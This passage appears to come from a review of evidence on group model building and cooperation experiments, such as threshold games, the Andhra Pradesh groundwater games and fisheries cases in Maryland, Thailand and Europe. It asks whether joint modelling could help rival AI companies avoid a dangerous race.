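The wide warning made no significant difference. Groups that got the narrow warning gave significantly more than groups that got none. Seven of them reached $120, compared with three of the groups without a warning, but with so few groups that difference could easily be chance. Complete safety would have cost the groups with the narrow warning $22 a player, and only two of the ten paid it. The experimenters ran the $120 groups, which had full certainty, after the others and didn't assign people to them at random, so the comparison between the two warnings and no warning is more reliable than the comparison with full certainty.

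Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Tavoni and others in which the players were unequal. For the first three rounds, the software made three players in each group pay the maximum and let the other three pay nothing. Once players could choose, groups that couldn't communicate kept to this pattern. In groups that could exchange pledges, the richer players offered to contribute more to make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and far more groups avoided the loss. However, players in that experiment knew the threshold, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's games pledges helped much less when players didn't know it.

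### A race whose danger point is in dispute

In an AI race, the expensive chips would represent months of delay or costly safety work, and the threshold would be the unknown amount of precaution needed to avoid a disaster. A joint modelling exercise that halved the uncertainty would be a success by most scientific standards, but in the Magdeburg game a range of 50 chips instead of 100 would still be three times too wide. Learning might therefore not visibly change behaviour until the estimate became very precise.

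The cut-off depends on the size of the loss, though. With a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200, an expensive chip would pay for itself if the loss were €95 instead of €15. People who think an AI disaster would be far worse than slowing down should therefore expect cooperation to survive much more uncertainty than it did in Magdeburg. The formula implies this, but the experiments didn't test it, because the loss was either fixed at €15 or averaged €15.

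A dispute is also worse in one respect than the uncertainty the students faced, because they all got the same odds from the experimenter and knew that they had. Suppose instead that one lab puts the threshold at 145 to 155 and its rival puts it at 100 to 200. The rival has no reason to buy expensive chips. If the first lab knows what the rival thinks, it can't count on the group reaching 150, so it has less reason to buy them too. In two of the Magdeburg groups that knew the threshold, one person was enough to cause the loss. A shared model could help even if it didn't make anybody's estimate more accurate, because each lab would know what range the other was using. But each side would also have a motive to argue for whichever estimate let it do less.

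Knowing more about the danger made these players safer, but the Armstrong race can become more dangerous when players know more about their rivals. This is another reason for a joint model to leave out who is ahead.

A sharp limit agreed on just to get cooperation going might not be believed. Barrett and Dannenberg think climate negotiators wanted scientists to set their limit because one set by politicians wouldn't have been credible. If people do believe a limit and it is wrong, they may contribute too little. The groups that knew the threshold gave 151 chips on average, almost exactly what they needed, and would have lost everything at stake if the true figure had been 160. Since the location of the climate threshold may never be certain enough, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs directly, for example with trade restrictions against countries that stay out of a treaty.

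Still, Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. If so, a workshop that only convinced sceptical participants that a danger point exists would help, though probably not enough.

### Does building the model make a difference?

In all of these experiments, the experimenter supplied the information. Advocates of group model building think participants learn more and agree more when they build the model themselves. Most of the evidence for this comes from case studies of successful projects, where a good facilitator or the special attention participants received might explain the result.

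*Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, by McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, reports one of the few controlled comparisons. The researchers divided 130 business students in Nijmegen into 26 groups of five. The students played the managers of the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine with falling profits, and had an hour to decide what to do. Each manager had information that the others lacked, and instructions to promote one department's interests as far as possible while finding a solution for the whole company. In half of the groups, a facilitator helped the students build a causal diagram. The other half held an ordinary meeting chaired by one of the students.

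Afterwards the students rated how carefully they had weighed the options, how creative and open the discussion had been, how well they had used the facts and how satisfied they were. The researchers also simulated how each group's decision would have affected the magazine's finances. They found no significant advantage for model building on any of these measures. For example, the modelling groups averaged 3.75 on a six-point scale for careful reasoning, and the other groups averaged 3.80.

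McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. An hour may be too short to learn a new procedure and use it. The case, which had only one major feedback loop, may have been simple enough to handle in an ordinary meeting, or already too difficult for people to turn into a good policy. Students with moderately experienced facilitators were more satisfied and reported better reasoning and more agreement than students with less experienced ones. But there were only five facilitators, none highly experienced, and the researchers hadn't planned to study this difference.

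McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018) later used the same magazine to test the diagram by itself, in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*. Some participants got only the minutes of a meeting, some built a causal loop diagram, some received a finished one, and some received a finished one along with all the information that was otherwise spread among the managers. Using a model did not affect how important people considered the critical information, how well they understood the structure of the problem or how confident they were in their decisions.

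We can learn little about groups from the 2018 result, however. According to *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, a conference abstract for what appears to be the same experiment, the 93 participants were students who each worked alone and imagined they belonged to a group. They couldn't argue with anybody or watch a colleague accept an arrow, so the experiment couldn't test the common-knowledge route. One positive sign was that, among the people who built a diagram, those who understood the problem better also tended to be more confident. That could be useful if confident people dominate a meeting, but it doesn't mean building the diagram improved anybody's understanding.

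A small French pilot comes closer to testing whether modelling changes what rivals do afterwards. Bonté, Farolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Building new kinds of meta-models to analyse experimentally (companion) modelling processes*, divided 20 students into groups of four. Three groups spent fifteen minutes drawing a model of an irrigation system they would share, while the other two did a jigsaw puzzle. Everyone then played a fifteen-round game about that system for real money. Players paid into a common borehole and chose how much water to use on their own land, and those upstream got their water first.

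The students who had built a model paid about as much into the borehole as the puzzle groups, roughly 1.4 units a round. They chose crops that needed more water and earned slightly more (0.72 units a round against 0.60). The gain was uneven, as the player furthest upstream did better than in the puzzle groups while the one furthest downstream ended up in debt. Bonté and colleagues conclude that modelling seemed to encourage upstream players to free-ride. Neither treatment came near the best outcome for the group, which was 2 units per player per round.

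With only five groups, this could be chance. The paper's significance tests count each player's decision in each round as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. But the result is plausible, and it is worrying for anyone who wants to try this with AI companies. A player who has just drawn the canal understands the advantage of being at the top of it. A company with the most chips or the best model might learn the same thing about its own position from a causal map, and the modellers would have helped it use that advantage.

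### A failure in Rotterdam

Real officials can be harder to work with than students. *Group Model Building in a Pressure Cooker* (Gerrits and Vaandrager, 2017) describes a project with 17 civil servants in Rotterdam, which had a record budget deficit. The city's strategists wanted to know how far they could cut spending on waste and street cleaning without setting off a downward spiral. An election was six months away, so to save time the modellers had the officials draft the first model themselves and drew them all from the same level of the organisation. To compensate for the narrow group, the modellers asked the officials to interview a wide range of people.

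Most of the officials interviewed their immediate colleagues instead. One explained that the organisation already had all the knowledge it needed. Few built a usable model, and those who had interviewed outsiders wrote down only what agreed with their own views. The strongest opponents stayed away from the sessions, and some of the others came mainly to defend their departments. At the final presentation, some participants found the model too complicated and others found nothing new in it. The strategists then turned out to have been hoping for a control panel for the whole city, and the project ended.

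Gerrits and Vaandrager saw no improvement in communication, shared language or consensus, although a few participants said they had learned something. They call the project a field experiment and advise against both shortcuts. But no comparable group of officials went through the full procedure, so it's hard to tell whether the shortcuts caused the failure. The project was also short of time, the department had been divided about it from the start, and trust in the organisation was already low. These problems might have made a more careful exercise fail too. The case is most useful as a list of things that can go wrong when participants have departmental interests to protect.

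### Groundwater games in Andhra Pradesh

The most encouraging field evidence comes from villages in southern India, where farmers pump irrigation water from shared aquifers. Meinzen-Dick, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Playing games to save water*, found that farmers attributed changes in the water level to rainfall and didn't mention their own choice of crops. This is a misperception problem much like Moxnes's, but also an incentive problem, since each farmer profits from water-intensive crops while the falling water level harms everyone.

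The game showed villagers how their crop choices affected the groundwater they shared. Five players started with 50 units of water. Each round, every player chose between a crop that used 1 unit of water and earned 2 units of money, and one that used 3 and earned 5. Then 5 units of water flowed back in. The water level stayed the same if everyone planted the first crop, but the game ended after four rounds if everyone planted the second. Players first chose without talking, then played again with up to a minute of discussion before each round. Afterwards, the facilitators invited the whole village to discuss the results and what they might mean for its own wells.

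The researchers worked in 26 villages and hamlets where two Indian non-governmental organisations were already active. They listed these by watershed and size, picked a random starting point and went down the list, assigning each place in turn to one of three conditions. In nine places, players earned money according to their results. In eight, the village association got a fixed donation instead. The other nine were controls, with surveys but no games. This method is nearly as good as assigning each village at random, and it spread the three conditions evenly over the area.

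Paying people individually made no difference to the crops they chose. Discussion made sustainable play more likely when the team returned a year later, but not in the first year. In the first year, women chose the crop that needed more water more often than men did, which surprised the researchers because women usually fetch the household's water. The team realised it had left household water out of the game, so for the second year it added household water and a written record of the water level. Players conserved more water that year, but nobody can tell whether this was because of the new rules or because their village had played before.

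The most important question is whether anything changed outside the game. Meinzen-Dick and colleagues report that a significantly higher proportion of the villages that had played later adopted water registers and rules for groundwater. On the scale of five outcome levels, that is a formal decision, which none of the other experiments here came close to measuring. But for this result the researchers compared the villages that played with all the villages in the same water programme that hadn't, not only with the nine assigned controls. Villages outside the original list may have differed in other ways, so the evidence is weaker than the careful assignment suggests. Adopting a rule also doesn't mean that farmers pump less, and the researchers say that games alone won't stop the depletion.

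Beliefs also seem to have changed. According to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), where Meinzen-Dick works, people in villages that had played were less likely than those in control villages to think that nobody should restrict a farmer's choice of crops, and they spoke more often of the need to cooperate. By November 2023, more than 4,500 communities in six Indian states had taken part in programmes that included such games. This shows that the method is cheap and popular enough to spread, but it doesn't show that the games save water.

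### From players to AI companies

Experiments with random assignment can establish causes in a way that case studies can't. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups differed only in what they knew about the threshold, so it is reasonable to conclude that the uncertainty made cooperation collapse. That conclusion applies to students who stood to lose about €15. Larger stakes could make people more careful, as the cut-off formula predicts, or make winning more tempting. The threshold games also had no prize for coming first, and a player who held back lost some money but didn't fall permanently behind.

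The players in the controlled experiments also didn't represent real organisations. The closest thing to an organised rival was a student told to defend the circulation department's interests. A company's delegate to a workshop might be completely persuaded by the model but still have to persuade a chief executive and investors who weren't there. The Rotterdam officials did represent real departments, and several used the sessions to advance their department's position.

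Cheating, or at least its effect, was also easy to see. In the threshold games, everyone eventually learned what each player had given. The Indian farmers chose their crops in private, but the whole group saw how far the water level had fallen after every round. But a company that trains a powerful model in secret can hide both its choice and how much closer it has brought everyone to the danger.

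## Evaluations that compare many modelling projects

Researchers have also compared reports of real projects in which organisations modelled their own problems. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom (2002), in *Group model building effectiveness*, reviewed 107 projects with details of both the modelling and its results. *Group Model Building Wins* (Dwyer and Stave, 2008) reports that 88% of these had positive results. That figure is hard to interpret because the projects defined and measured success so differently that the reviewers called for standard methods of assessment.

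### Counting what modellers reported

The same team's earlier review of 81 projects shows how the counting worked. Rouwette and colleagues searched conference proceedings, the journal *System Dynamics Review* and one publisher's books for projects in which the client had at least helped to frame the problem. One reviewer noted which outcomes each report mentioned, and a second checked the entries. For example, they recorded insight as an outcome when a modeller had written that "star shells of insight burst around us".

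| Outcome | Achieved | Not achieved | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight into the problem | 67 | 4 | 10 |
| Better communication | 31 | 1 | 49 |
| Consensus | 27 or 37 | 3 | 51 or 41 |
| Commitment to the conclusions | 27 | 3 | 51 |
| Changed behaviour | 21 | 1 | 59 |
| Common language | 6 | 2 | 73 |
| Changes in the organisation | 33 | 3 | 45 |

(The review gives 37 projects that reached consensus, but the two groups of projects behind that total add up to 27.)

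Hardly anyone reported a failure, but for most outcomes the most common entry is a blank. Of the 64 projects that dealt with real-world problems, 33 led to some change in the organisation, such as a new personnel policy. That is a success rate of about 52% if a blank means that nothing changed, and 92% if the blanks are left out. Rouwette and colleagues chose the lower figure, but added that it might be too low, because many modellers wrote their reports as soon as the project ended. In 19 projects, modellers also reported that the changes had good results, for example for profit or morale.

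Only 14 of the 81 projects measured outcomes with numbers, and 12 of those relied on a questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards. The other two used more objective tests. In both, participants understood the problem better after the sessions, but the results on agreement were weaker. In one, a Dutch project on health insurance, participants' mental models did not become significantly more alike. In the other, participants agreed more about the goals of the system but not significantly more about strategies for changing it. Competing AI companies could easily agree that nobody wants a disaster but still disagree about who should slow down.

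In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016) counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987. They found support for a range of outcomes, particularly for participants' learning and behaviour, and "some evidence" that model building improves communication and consensus more than traditional facilitation does. But nobody had compared group model building with other methods for structuring a problem, so an equally careful procedure without causal diagrams might work just as well. They also found little evidence to help practitioners choose between modelling tools.

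### Two committees in Las Vegas

Most projects have no comparison group, because an organisation rarely tackles the same problem twice. Las Vegas came close in March 2004, when two public bodies independently set up groups to recommend how to manage growth in the metropolitan area. One group, the Community Growth Task Force, had 17 citizens from seven areas of interest and met 21 times over 13 months with two professional facilitators. The other worked on land use, transport and air quality. It had 12 to 15 staff from 11 local government bodies and met about 40 times over 18 months to build a system dynamics model. Dwyer and Stave facilitated the modelling group themselves.

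They sorted 1,657 comments from the Task Force and 1,112 from the modelling group by subject. In the Task Force, roughly 30% of the discussion was about the problem, more than 40% about solutions, and less than 5% about causes. Its members started proposing solutions almost immediately, went back to defining the problem halfway through, and then returned to solutions. One member complained that they "kept mixing the problem and potential solutions in the same pot". The modelling group discussed the problem first, then its causes, then the alternatives.

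Dwyer and Stave also used documents, interviews and observation to score each group from 0 to 4 on qualities such as open communication, handling of conflict, commitment and consensus. The modelling group did better on every measure of how the group worked and what it achieved, although the Task Force had started with slight advantages. One member of the modelling group said its consensus was strong because members had helped build the model and "the hood was up".

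This comparison is more informative than a single success story, but it has several weaknesses. Any group that has to draw a causal diagram will talk more about causes, so the pattern of comments mostly confirms that people followed the procedure. Government staff may also have found it easier to agree than citizens chosen to represent different interests, and they had about twice as many meetings. The scoring could have favoured the modelling group too. The researchers gave a behaviour 2 out of 4 when they saw no sign of it either way. They had watched nearly all the modelling group's meetings live but only about half of the Task Force's, mostly on video, so missing information was more likely to pull the Task Force's scores towards the middle. The scores also cover only the groups' own work and do not measure whether either set of recommendations changed how Las Vegas grew.

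### What people believe before, after and a year later

Evaluators can also compare participants' beliefs about the problem instead of relying on their opinions of the workshop. In *Assessing the efficacy of a group model building workshop*, Valcourt, Walters and colleagues (2020) interviewed participants before several community workshops. They turned each interview into a causal loop diagram and compared these diagrams with the map the group later drew. Participants were more closely aligned on factors, causal links and feedback in the workshops than in the interviews. Some of this alignment is unavoidable with a single map, though, because the group must either include or omit each arrow, and someone who disagrees with an arrow may accept it just to keep the meeting moving.

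Researchers in New Zealand tested people individually, then again a year later. *Evaluation of group model building in a strategy implementation context* (Scott, Cavana and colleagues, 2012) describes four workshops at a large government department that needed to put a new strategy into practice. Participants spent three hours drawing a causal loop diagram and looking for the points where action would have most effect. Of the 52 people who attended, 40 completed the surveys. On average, they thought the workshops had improved communication, insight, consensus and commitment more than a normal meeting would have, although they were comparing the workshops with a meeting they imagined.

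Each group met once more, for two hours, and then the department went through a major merger. It never carried out the workshops' conclusions or formally discussed them again. This was useful for research, because nothing official had reminded participants of what they had decided. Scott, Cavana and Cameron interviewed 30 of them a year later for *Evaluating long-term impact of qualitative system dynamics workshops on participant mental models*. Seventeen barely remembered the workshop. Six recalled changing their own views, and 14 believed that other people's views had moved closer to their own.

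Their written answers, however, became more alike and were still so a year later. On all three occasions, participants listed the most important actions for achieving their group's part of the strategy. Each distinct answer came from an average of 1.8 people before the workshop, 4.3 immediately afterwards and 4.1 a year later. About 48% of the answers given after a year matched what the same person had written immediately after the workshop, and only 16% matched what they had written before it.

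The researchers also asked people to rank their own answers from before and after the workshop, shown in random order without saying who had written them. Nineteen of 27 ranked their post-workshop answers higher. Participants showed no significant preference when ranking answers from a workshop they hadn't attended, so the later answers did not seem better to readers in general. However, the preference for later answers was statistically significant in only two of the four groups, and every participant worked for the same department.

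Scott (2017), in *Explaining how group model building supports enduring agreement*, suggests that such agreement lasts because participants complete a structured task and produce a tangible representation of a complex system, which shows causal links and is easy for them to change. This explanation combines mechanisms that earlier researchers had proposed, and it fits the remark about the open hood in Las Vegas. But the New Zealand case also shows that agreement can last and still achieve little when the organisation's plans change.

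### The Protocol of Canberra

Companion modellers needed a way to compare projects that used different methods, such as role-playing games and computer simulations. French and Australian researchers developed the Protocol of Canberra for a planned evaluation of 30 projects around the world, most of which used companion modelling. In *Evaluating Participatory Modeling*, Jones, Perez and colleagues (2008) explain the protocol and try it on three cases.

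The evaluator first gives the designers a questionnaire about the local conflict, the project's aims and each method they used, including why they chose it, what they expected it to do and what happened. The evaluator and the designers then pick out the steps that mattered most, and the evaluator asks participants what they gained from those steps. The evaluator compares the two sets of answers to distinguish what the project should have done in theory from what participants experienced.

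Jones and colleagues looked for three outcomes: a space where people could exchange views, shared knowledge, and collective practices. They found a space for exchange in all three cases. Results on shared knowledge were mixed, and were strongest in a regional planning project in Australia that had held more than 50 workshops. None of the projects had achieved much on collective practices, although one, on managing an Australian estuary, was still under way. In a groundwater project in Kiribati, uncompromising players blocked the final discussion, and the funding body then ignored the results and pursued its own solutions. Yet most of the landowners who had played said they had changed their own practices to protect their water.

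The trial also exposed problems with asking people about a project long after it has ended. The evaluation in Kiribati took place three years after a two-day workshop, and some participants had forgotten the details or confused the workshop with other water programmes. Hardly anyone criticised it, possibly because of local culture or the use of an interpreter. Designers' and participants' accounts differed most in Kiribati. The designers wished they had insisted on English, because they would never be able to analyse much of what people had said, while one participant thought communication had been effective because people used their own language.

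The accounts were closest in the estuary project, where the evaluator attended the workshops and participants filled in questionnaires straight afterwards. Jones and colleagues therefore favour evaluating a project while it is running. However, the evaluator also discussed events with the project team, which may partly explain why their accounts matched. Farolfi, Gumede and colleagues evaluated a companion modelling project in South Africa's Kat River valley both while it was running and afterwards, and concluded that it had been useful to the local water users' association.

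### Recording officials' beliefs in the Mekong region

A project in the wider Mekong region recorded participants' beliefs as it progressed. *Designing a simulation-supported learning process for decision makers in the Mekong region* (Smajgl, Ward and Egan, 2013) describes workshops between 2010 and 2013 with officials from five countries, on subjects such as hydropower, irrigation, rubber plantations and sea-level rise. The officials chose the questions and the measures of success but did not help build the agent-based model, which the researchers based on surveys and expert advice.

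Smajgl and colleagues did this because they wanted to challenge beliefs, and a model built from participants' assumptions is less likely to contradict those assumptions. At the workshops, trained note-takers wrote down every statement about what causes what. The researchers later put these statements next to the evidence and left the officials to find their own mistakes. They presented the model's results as a reason for doubt and never as a prediction.

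The note-takers recorded about 150 beliefs, of which about 70 concerned the subjects under study. The evidence contradicted 24 of these, including the beliefs that large irrigation schemes help to reduce poverty and that a collapse of fish stocks in Cambodia's Tonle Sap lake would drive many people to leave the area. It did not contradict the other two-thirds or so, which limits how much correcting officials' misunderstandings can be expected to achieve. Smajgl and colleagues report major shifts in thinking and consider them likely to affect future investments, but officials had not yet made those decisions.

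The approach ran into trouble in Vietnam. Officials from competing ministries had been willing to study the system together until one finding exposed a policy conflict between two central ministries. Four senior participants dominated the final workshop, and the group couldn't produce an action plan. The researchers then held another, more technical workshop on land use and more sustainable strategies. This restarted the discussion but also moved it away from the politics behind the problem. The researchers concluded that, in countries without democratic structures, it is better to begin with solutions and challenge people's beliefs more gently.

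### Results by level of outcome

On the five-level scale, the evidence becomes thinner as the outcome moves further from the workshop.

| Outcome level | What the evaluations found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Insight in 67 of 81 projects; new views still visible after a year in New Zealand | Fairly good, but the size of the gain is unclear |
| Agreement in the room | Better communication in 31 of the 32 projects that mention it; more consensus in the Las Vegas modelling group | Fairly good for communication, weaker for agreement on what to do |
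| Formal decision | Rarely counted separately; higher-level plans overtook the groups' conclusions in New Zealand and Kiribati | Very thin |
| Implementation | Changes in the organisation in 33 of 64 projects on real problems | Weak, mostly from modellers' own reports |
| Change in the resource or risk | Good results, such as for profit or morale, in 19 projects | Very weak |

### Who reports and who takes part

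Even at the first two levels, much of the evidence comes from people with a reason to be positive. More than three-quarters of the reports in the 81-project review relied largely on what clients told the modellers, individually or in a group. Rouwette and colleagues cite a modeller's warning that client and consultant may both play down failures to save face. They also cite critics who think that participants tend to give the answer the researcher wants and that one person can dominate a group discussion of whether the project worked.

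The reviewers still thought these reports worth using. Modellers usually backed up a claim of insight with something specific, such as a client who had never realised how much the reward system affected the quality of work. Clients had co-authored 11 of the publications, which gave them a chance to correct the account or, as the reviewers admit, to save face. Other people could in principle observe and check the 21 changes in behaviour. The New Zealand follow-up adds another argument, because participants there seem to have underestimated how much their own views had changed. Self-reports can be wrong in either direction, so collecting more of them won't solve the problem.

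Unpublished failures are harder to account for. Nobody knows how much less likely a project that produced no insight is to be published than one that did. If it were only a fifth as likely, the review's 4 failures would represent 20, and the success rate would fall from 94% to 77%. Confidentiality also keeps consultants' projects out of journals, and some of those may have succeeded. Gerrits and Vaandrager's account of the failure in Rotterdam is one of the few published reports of a clearly negative result.

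A report written the day after a workshop will understate the workshop's effects if changes take a year to appear, and overstate them if agreements break down within a month. Akkermans and Vennix (1997) looked more closely at six projects in organisations working on real strategic problems, and rejected some of the field's hypotheses about what makes such projects effective.

These results are hard to apply to AI companies, mainly because of who took part. About half of the 81 projects took place in companies, including 11 in oil producers, and most participants were line managers. They could disagree sharply about a production line or a budget, but they usually had the same employer, and somebody in the organisation had wanted the exercise enough to arrange it. People in that position may need only a better conversation, so a high success rate among them is weak evidence that modelling would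 help parties who gain when the others lose.

Rouwette and colleagues suggest testing the method where it seems least likely to work, such as in a highly politicised organisation. One of their 81 projects, from Akkermans's doctoral research, dealt with a politically sensitive issue that was also too broad for the group to focus on. The project produced no insight, commitment, common language or consensus, and it did not improve communication or change the organisation.

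## Fisheries cases

Fishing fleets are more like AI companies than the line managers of a single firm are, because boats compete for the same fish. Fisheries also have regulators and long catch records, so researchers can in principle check whether a rule changed and the stock recovered after a workshop reached an agreement.

### Oysters in Maryland

Disputes over oysters led to gunfire in Maryland in the late 1800s and are still fierce, according to Maryland Reporter's *Environmentalists, watermen forge compromise on oysters*. One dispute was over the state's oyster sanctuaries. The Chesapeake Research Consortium reports that watermen (the Chesapeake Bay's commercial fishers) felt their livelihoods were at risk and wanted to harvest in the sanctuaries, while environmentalists thought this could ruin any hope of restoring the reefs.

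In February 2016, scientists from the University of Maryland Center for Environmental Science convened 16 people for OysterFutures, a $2 million research project on the Choptank and Little Choptank rivers. The organisers chose the members by asking people in each interest group who would represent them credibly. North (2019), who led the project, lists six watermen, an oyster buyer, two oyster farmers, five people from citizen and nonprofit groups, a state official and a federal official. At the first meeting, the members agreed to send their recommendations to the head of the Maryland Department of Natural Resources, which regulates the fishery (OysterFutures, 2016).

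Professional facilitators from Florida State University ran the meetings. An option needed at least 75% support to go forward, or 12 votes if all 16 members voted. The nine industry members couldn't pass anything without three others, while the six watermen could block any option by voting together, as could the five members from citizen and nonprofit groups.

The OysterFutures Stakeholder Workgroup's *Recommendations for Oyster Management and Restoration* (2018) describes the model, which the members and the scientists developed together. It had 1,132 patches of oyster habitat, based on sonar surveys and the members' knowledge. Simulated oysters spawned, currents carried their larvae to other patches, and the young oysters lived or died depending on the riverbed, disease and harvesting. The scientists simulated each option over 25 years. They reported more than 25 results from each run,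 such as the number of oysters, the harvest revenue and the nitrogen removed from the water, so a waterman and an environmentalist could each find the figure they cared about.

Over nine meetings in two years, the members proposed and rated options, explained their objections and revised the options. They considered more than 100, kept 29, and unanimously approved the whole package in March 2018.

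The package was partly a trade. Watermen would get to use hand tongs (long-handled rakes) in part of one sanctuary on a two-year rotation, and environmentalists would get the planned restoration work in two rivers completed. Much of the rest called for more state spending on shell, young oysters and enforcement, which was easier to agree on because both sides would benefit. The group was more cautious about issues that could have divided its members. It only asked the department to "evaluate" limiting who may fish for oysters and raising the industry's fees and taxes.

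The unanimous vote reached the second of the five outcome levels, agreement in the room. The team describes this consensus as the main outcome in its project summary at BCO-DMO, an ocean-science data repository. OysterFutures (2018) briefed the Chesapeake Bay Commission, and OysterFutures (2020) described the process to an advisory board for Apalachicola Bay in Florida. Wilberg (2022), who had led the modelling, spoke to the Apalachicola project again, and Wilberg (2024) presented the model two years later. These presentations show clear interest in the method, but they aren't evidence that Maryland's rules or its oysters changed.

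In any case, it is too early for data on the oysters to settle the matter. For most options, the model showed strong benefits only after about ten years, so even if the state had adopted the whole package in 2018, those benefits would not have been expected until about 2028.

### King mackerel in the south-eastern United States

FishSmart, another UMCES project, dealt with the Atlantic stock of king mackerel. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation funded the project, according to the UMCES announcement. A workgroup of people with differing views used models to examine the effects of possible rules and agreed on three recommendations for keeping the stock from becoming overfished. According to the Outdoor Writers Association of America's *Project FishSmart is the model for common-sense fisheries management*, the regional fishery council then voted to include all three in its public scoping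 document, which councils use to collect comments before drafting rules.

FishSmart therefore got slightly further than agreement among its participants, since a regulator formally took up the proposals, but it did not reach a decision on the rules. It was also a fairly easy case. Ihde and Nussman warned in *Project FishSmart* (2008) that species with more conflict between the parties would probably need more meetings. Nussman was president of the American Sportfishing Association, and both announcements quote his praise for the project, so these sources are not independent assessments.

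### Razor clams in Thailand

Don Hoi Lot is a group of sandbars at the mouth of the Mae Klong river, 74 kilometres from Bangkok. At low tide, villagers dip a stick in lime and poke it into a razor clam's hole, and the clam jumps out. About 2,000 people harvested clams there in the early 2000s. The conflict was mainly among the harvesters, though the traders who bought the clams also had a stake.

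Researchers from Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and the French institute CIRAD began a companion modelling project there in 2004. Worrapimphong, Gajaseni and colleagues (2010), in *A companion modeling approach applied to fishery management*, describe two sessions of a role-playing game in which local people proposed rules to test. The options were to close areas in rotation, give each harvester a quota, or do both. Every participant except the clam trader accepted the idea of quotas.

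*Integrated and Collaborative Ecological and Socio-Economic Modelling for Sustainable Razor Clam Management* (Worrapimphong, 2010) then tested these rules in an agent-based model. Its sandbar was a grid of 141 by 141 squares, each one metre wide. On a working day, a virtual fisherman visited 100 to 200 squares and took between 30% and all of the clams longer than 4 cm, moving each time to the neighbouring square with the most clams. With few fishermen, individual quotas protected the clams best. As more joined, each caught less than the quota anyway, so the quotas stopped making a difference. With more than 40 fishermen, a combination of quotas and rotating reserves worked best.

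In 2006 the researchers presented their results to the provincial governor, who promised to look after the clams. He was soon transferred, and his successor didn't follow up.

The clam population then collapsed, with Worrapimphong's counts falling from 5.7 per square metre in 2004–05 to 0.5 in 2008–09, the lowest density on record. The sandbar had become muddier, horse mussels had spread over almost half of it, and he suspected that a new port was obstructing the current. The model included none of these changes. Its simulated clams had averaged about 120 per square metre, and Worrapimphong admits that they may have reproduced too easily, which would have made the population look more resilient than it was.

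The collapse revived the project. In June 2009, with help from a government agency and a non-governmental organisation, 28 people formed a conservation group led by a villager who had been the researchers' local facilitator. They decided to close about 12 hectares, an idea from the earlier modelling work, and in late September they went to mark the area with bamboo poles and flags. About ten people from Laem Yai, a village across the river mouth, arrived by boat and stopped them. Laem Yai villagers gathered a different clam from the same sand, and closing the area would have shut them out too. After talks at a health centre, the conservation group moved the reserve and reduced it to about 3.5 hectares. Two weeks later the two groups marked it out together.

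So the project reached the fourth outcome level, implementation, without a formal decision by anyone in authority. In 1998, by contrast, an earlier governor had declared a reserve, but nobody put it into practice.

It is less clear whether the reserve helped the clams. Between October 2009 and January 2010, the conservation group counted about 5 clams per square metre inside it, ten times the average in the 2008–09 survey. But that earlier survey covered a much larger area, and many people had stopped harvesting because so few clams were left. Worrapimphong compared the reserve with the previous year's figures, not with unprotected sand in the same months, so the difference could reflect a better location or a general recovery.

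The group also had no power to enforce rules. Many harvesters illegally mixed caustic soda into their lime to make it stronger. A campaign persuaded some to stop, but they then earned less than those who carried on. Even members of the conservation group who had taken part in the modelling since 2005 kept using caustic soda, because they would otherwise have caught less than their neighbours. They did this even though they understood the danger to the clams and cared enough to spend their own time and money protecting them.

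### Four European fisheries

European fishers often distrust the models that scientists use to advise on catch limits. JAKFISH, a three-year research project with ten partners from the EU and Norway, looked for better ways of involving fishers and other interested parties (CORDIS, *Final Report Summary*). *The added value of participatory modelling in fisheries management* (Röckmann, Ulrich and colleagues, 2012) compares the project's four cases.

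| Fishery | What people did | Result | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Baltic herring | Scientists and stakeholders chose and compared possible rules for setting the catch | Consensus on one rule, which they sent to the European Commission | Agreement in the room |
| Central Baltic herring | Six stakeholders each built a causal model, and scientists merged them | Better understanding of where their views differed | Learning |
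| Mediterranean swordfish | Scientists simulated recovery measures and discussed them with officials and Greek fishers | Member states of the international tuna commission agreed on a seasonal closure | Formal decision |
| North Sea Nephrops (langoustine) | Scientists attempted a new model while fishers held meetings in several ports | No modelling results, but fishers felt that people had listened to them | Learning |

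Members of the western Baltic herring group spent most of a year getting to know one another and working out what the problem was. They agreed on how the total catch should respond to the state of the stock, but had not settled how to divide it between areas and fleets. No long-term plan was in force when Röckmann and colleagues wrote. North-east Atlantic states have had similar trouble dividing up mackerel.

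The central Baltic case was mostly an academic exercise. Its six participants disagreed about what made the herring grow slowly and die, but including their different views hardly changed the advice on how to manage the fishery. Rivals may therefore not need to agree on every link in a causal model before they can agree on what to do. However, the exercise left out disagreements about how to interpret the fishery's data, and Röckmann and colleagues expect that including those would have led to more conflicting advice.

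The langoustine project took the most time and produced the least modelling. Fishers on small coastal boats wanted protection from larger competitors, while those on larger boats wanted to keep moving freely between fishing grounds. The scientists hoped to build an ambitious model that tracked langoustines by size, sex, area and time. They didn't know what the stakeholders wanted them to test, and the stakeholders didn't know what they could ask for. Staff changes and attempts to adapt unsuitable software caused further delays. The port meetings went better, and almost all the fishers there supported long-term plans, though many still distrusted fisheries science and management. Röckmann and colleagues conclude that the scientists should have dealt with the conflict between the fleets first.

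The swordfish closure is the only clear formal decision among the European cases. The biological reason for it was easy to explain, and the member states thought they could enforce it on every fleet. But the tuna commission had already asked for an evaluation of temporary closures, and its scientific committee had outlined the options, before the project joined the process. Simulations suggested that the closure could let the stock recover, but this is a forecast, not an observed recovery.

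### The model or the meetings

Although Röckmann and colleagues did the modelling themselves, they concluded that modelling should not be the priority in real disputes, and that scientists and stakeholders first need to define the problem together.

The Thai case supports the same conclusion. The conservation group set up a reserve without quotas, although the simulations had favoured quotas, either alone or combined with a reserve. It also planned to move the reserve within three to five months, although participants in the earlier project had concluded that rotating reserves don't work well if each closure is too short. The group had taken an idea from the process but largely ignored the numerical results. When Worrapimphong asked participants in a final workshop how they would use the simulation, they mainly suggested teaching young fishers and visitors about conservation.

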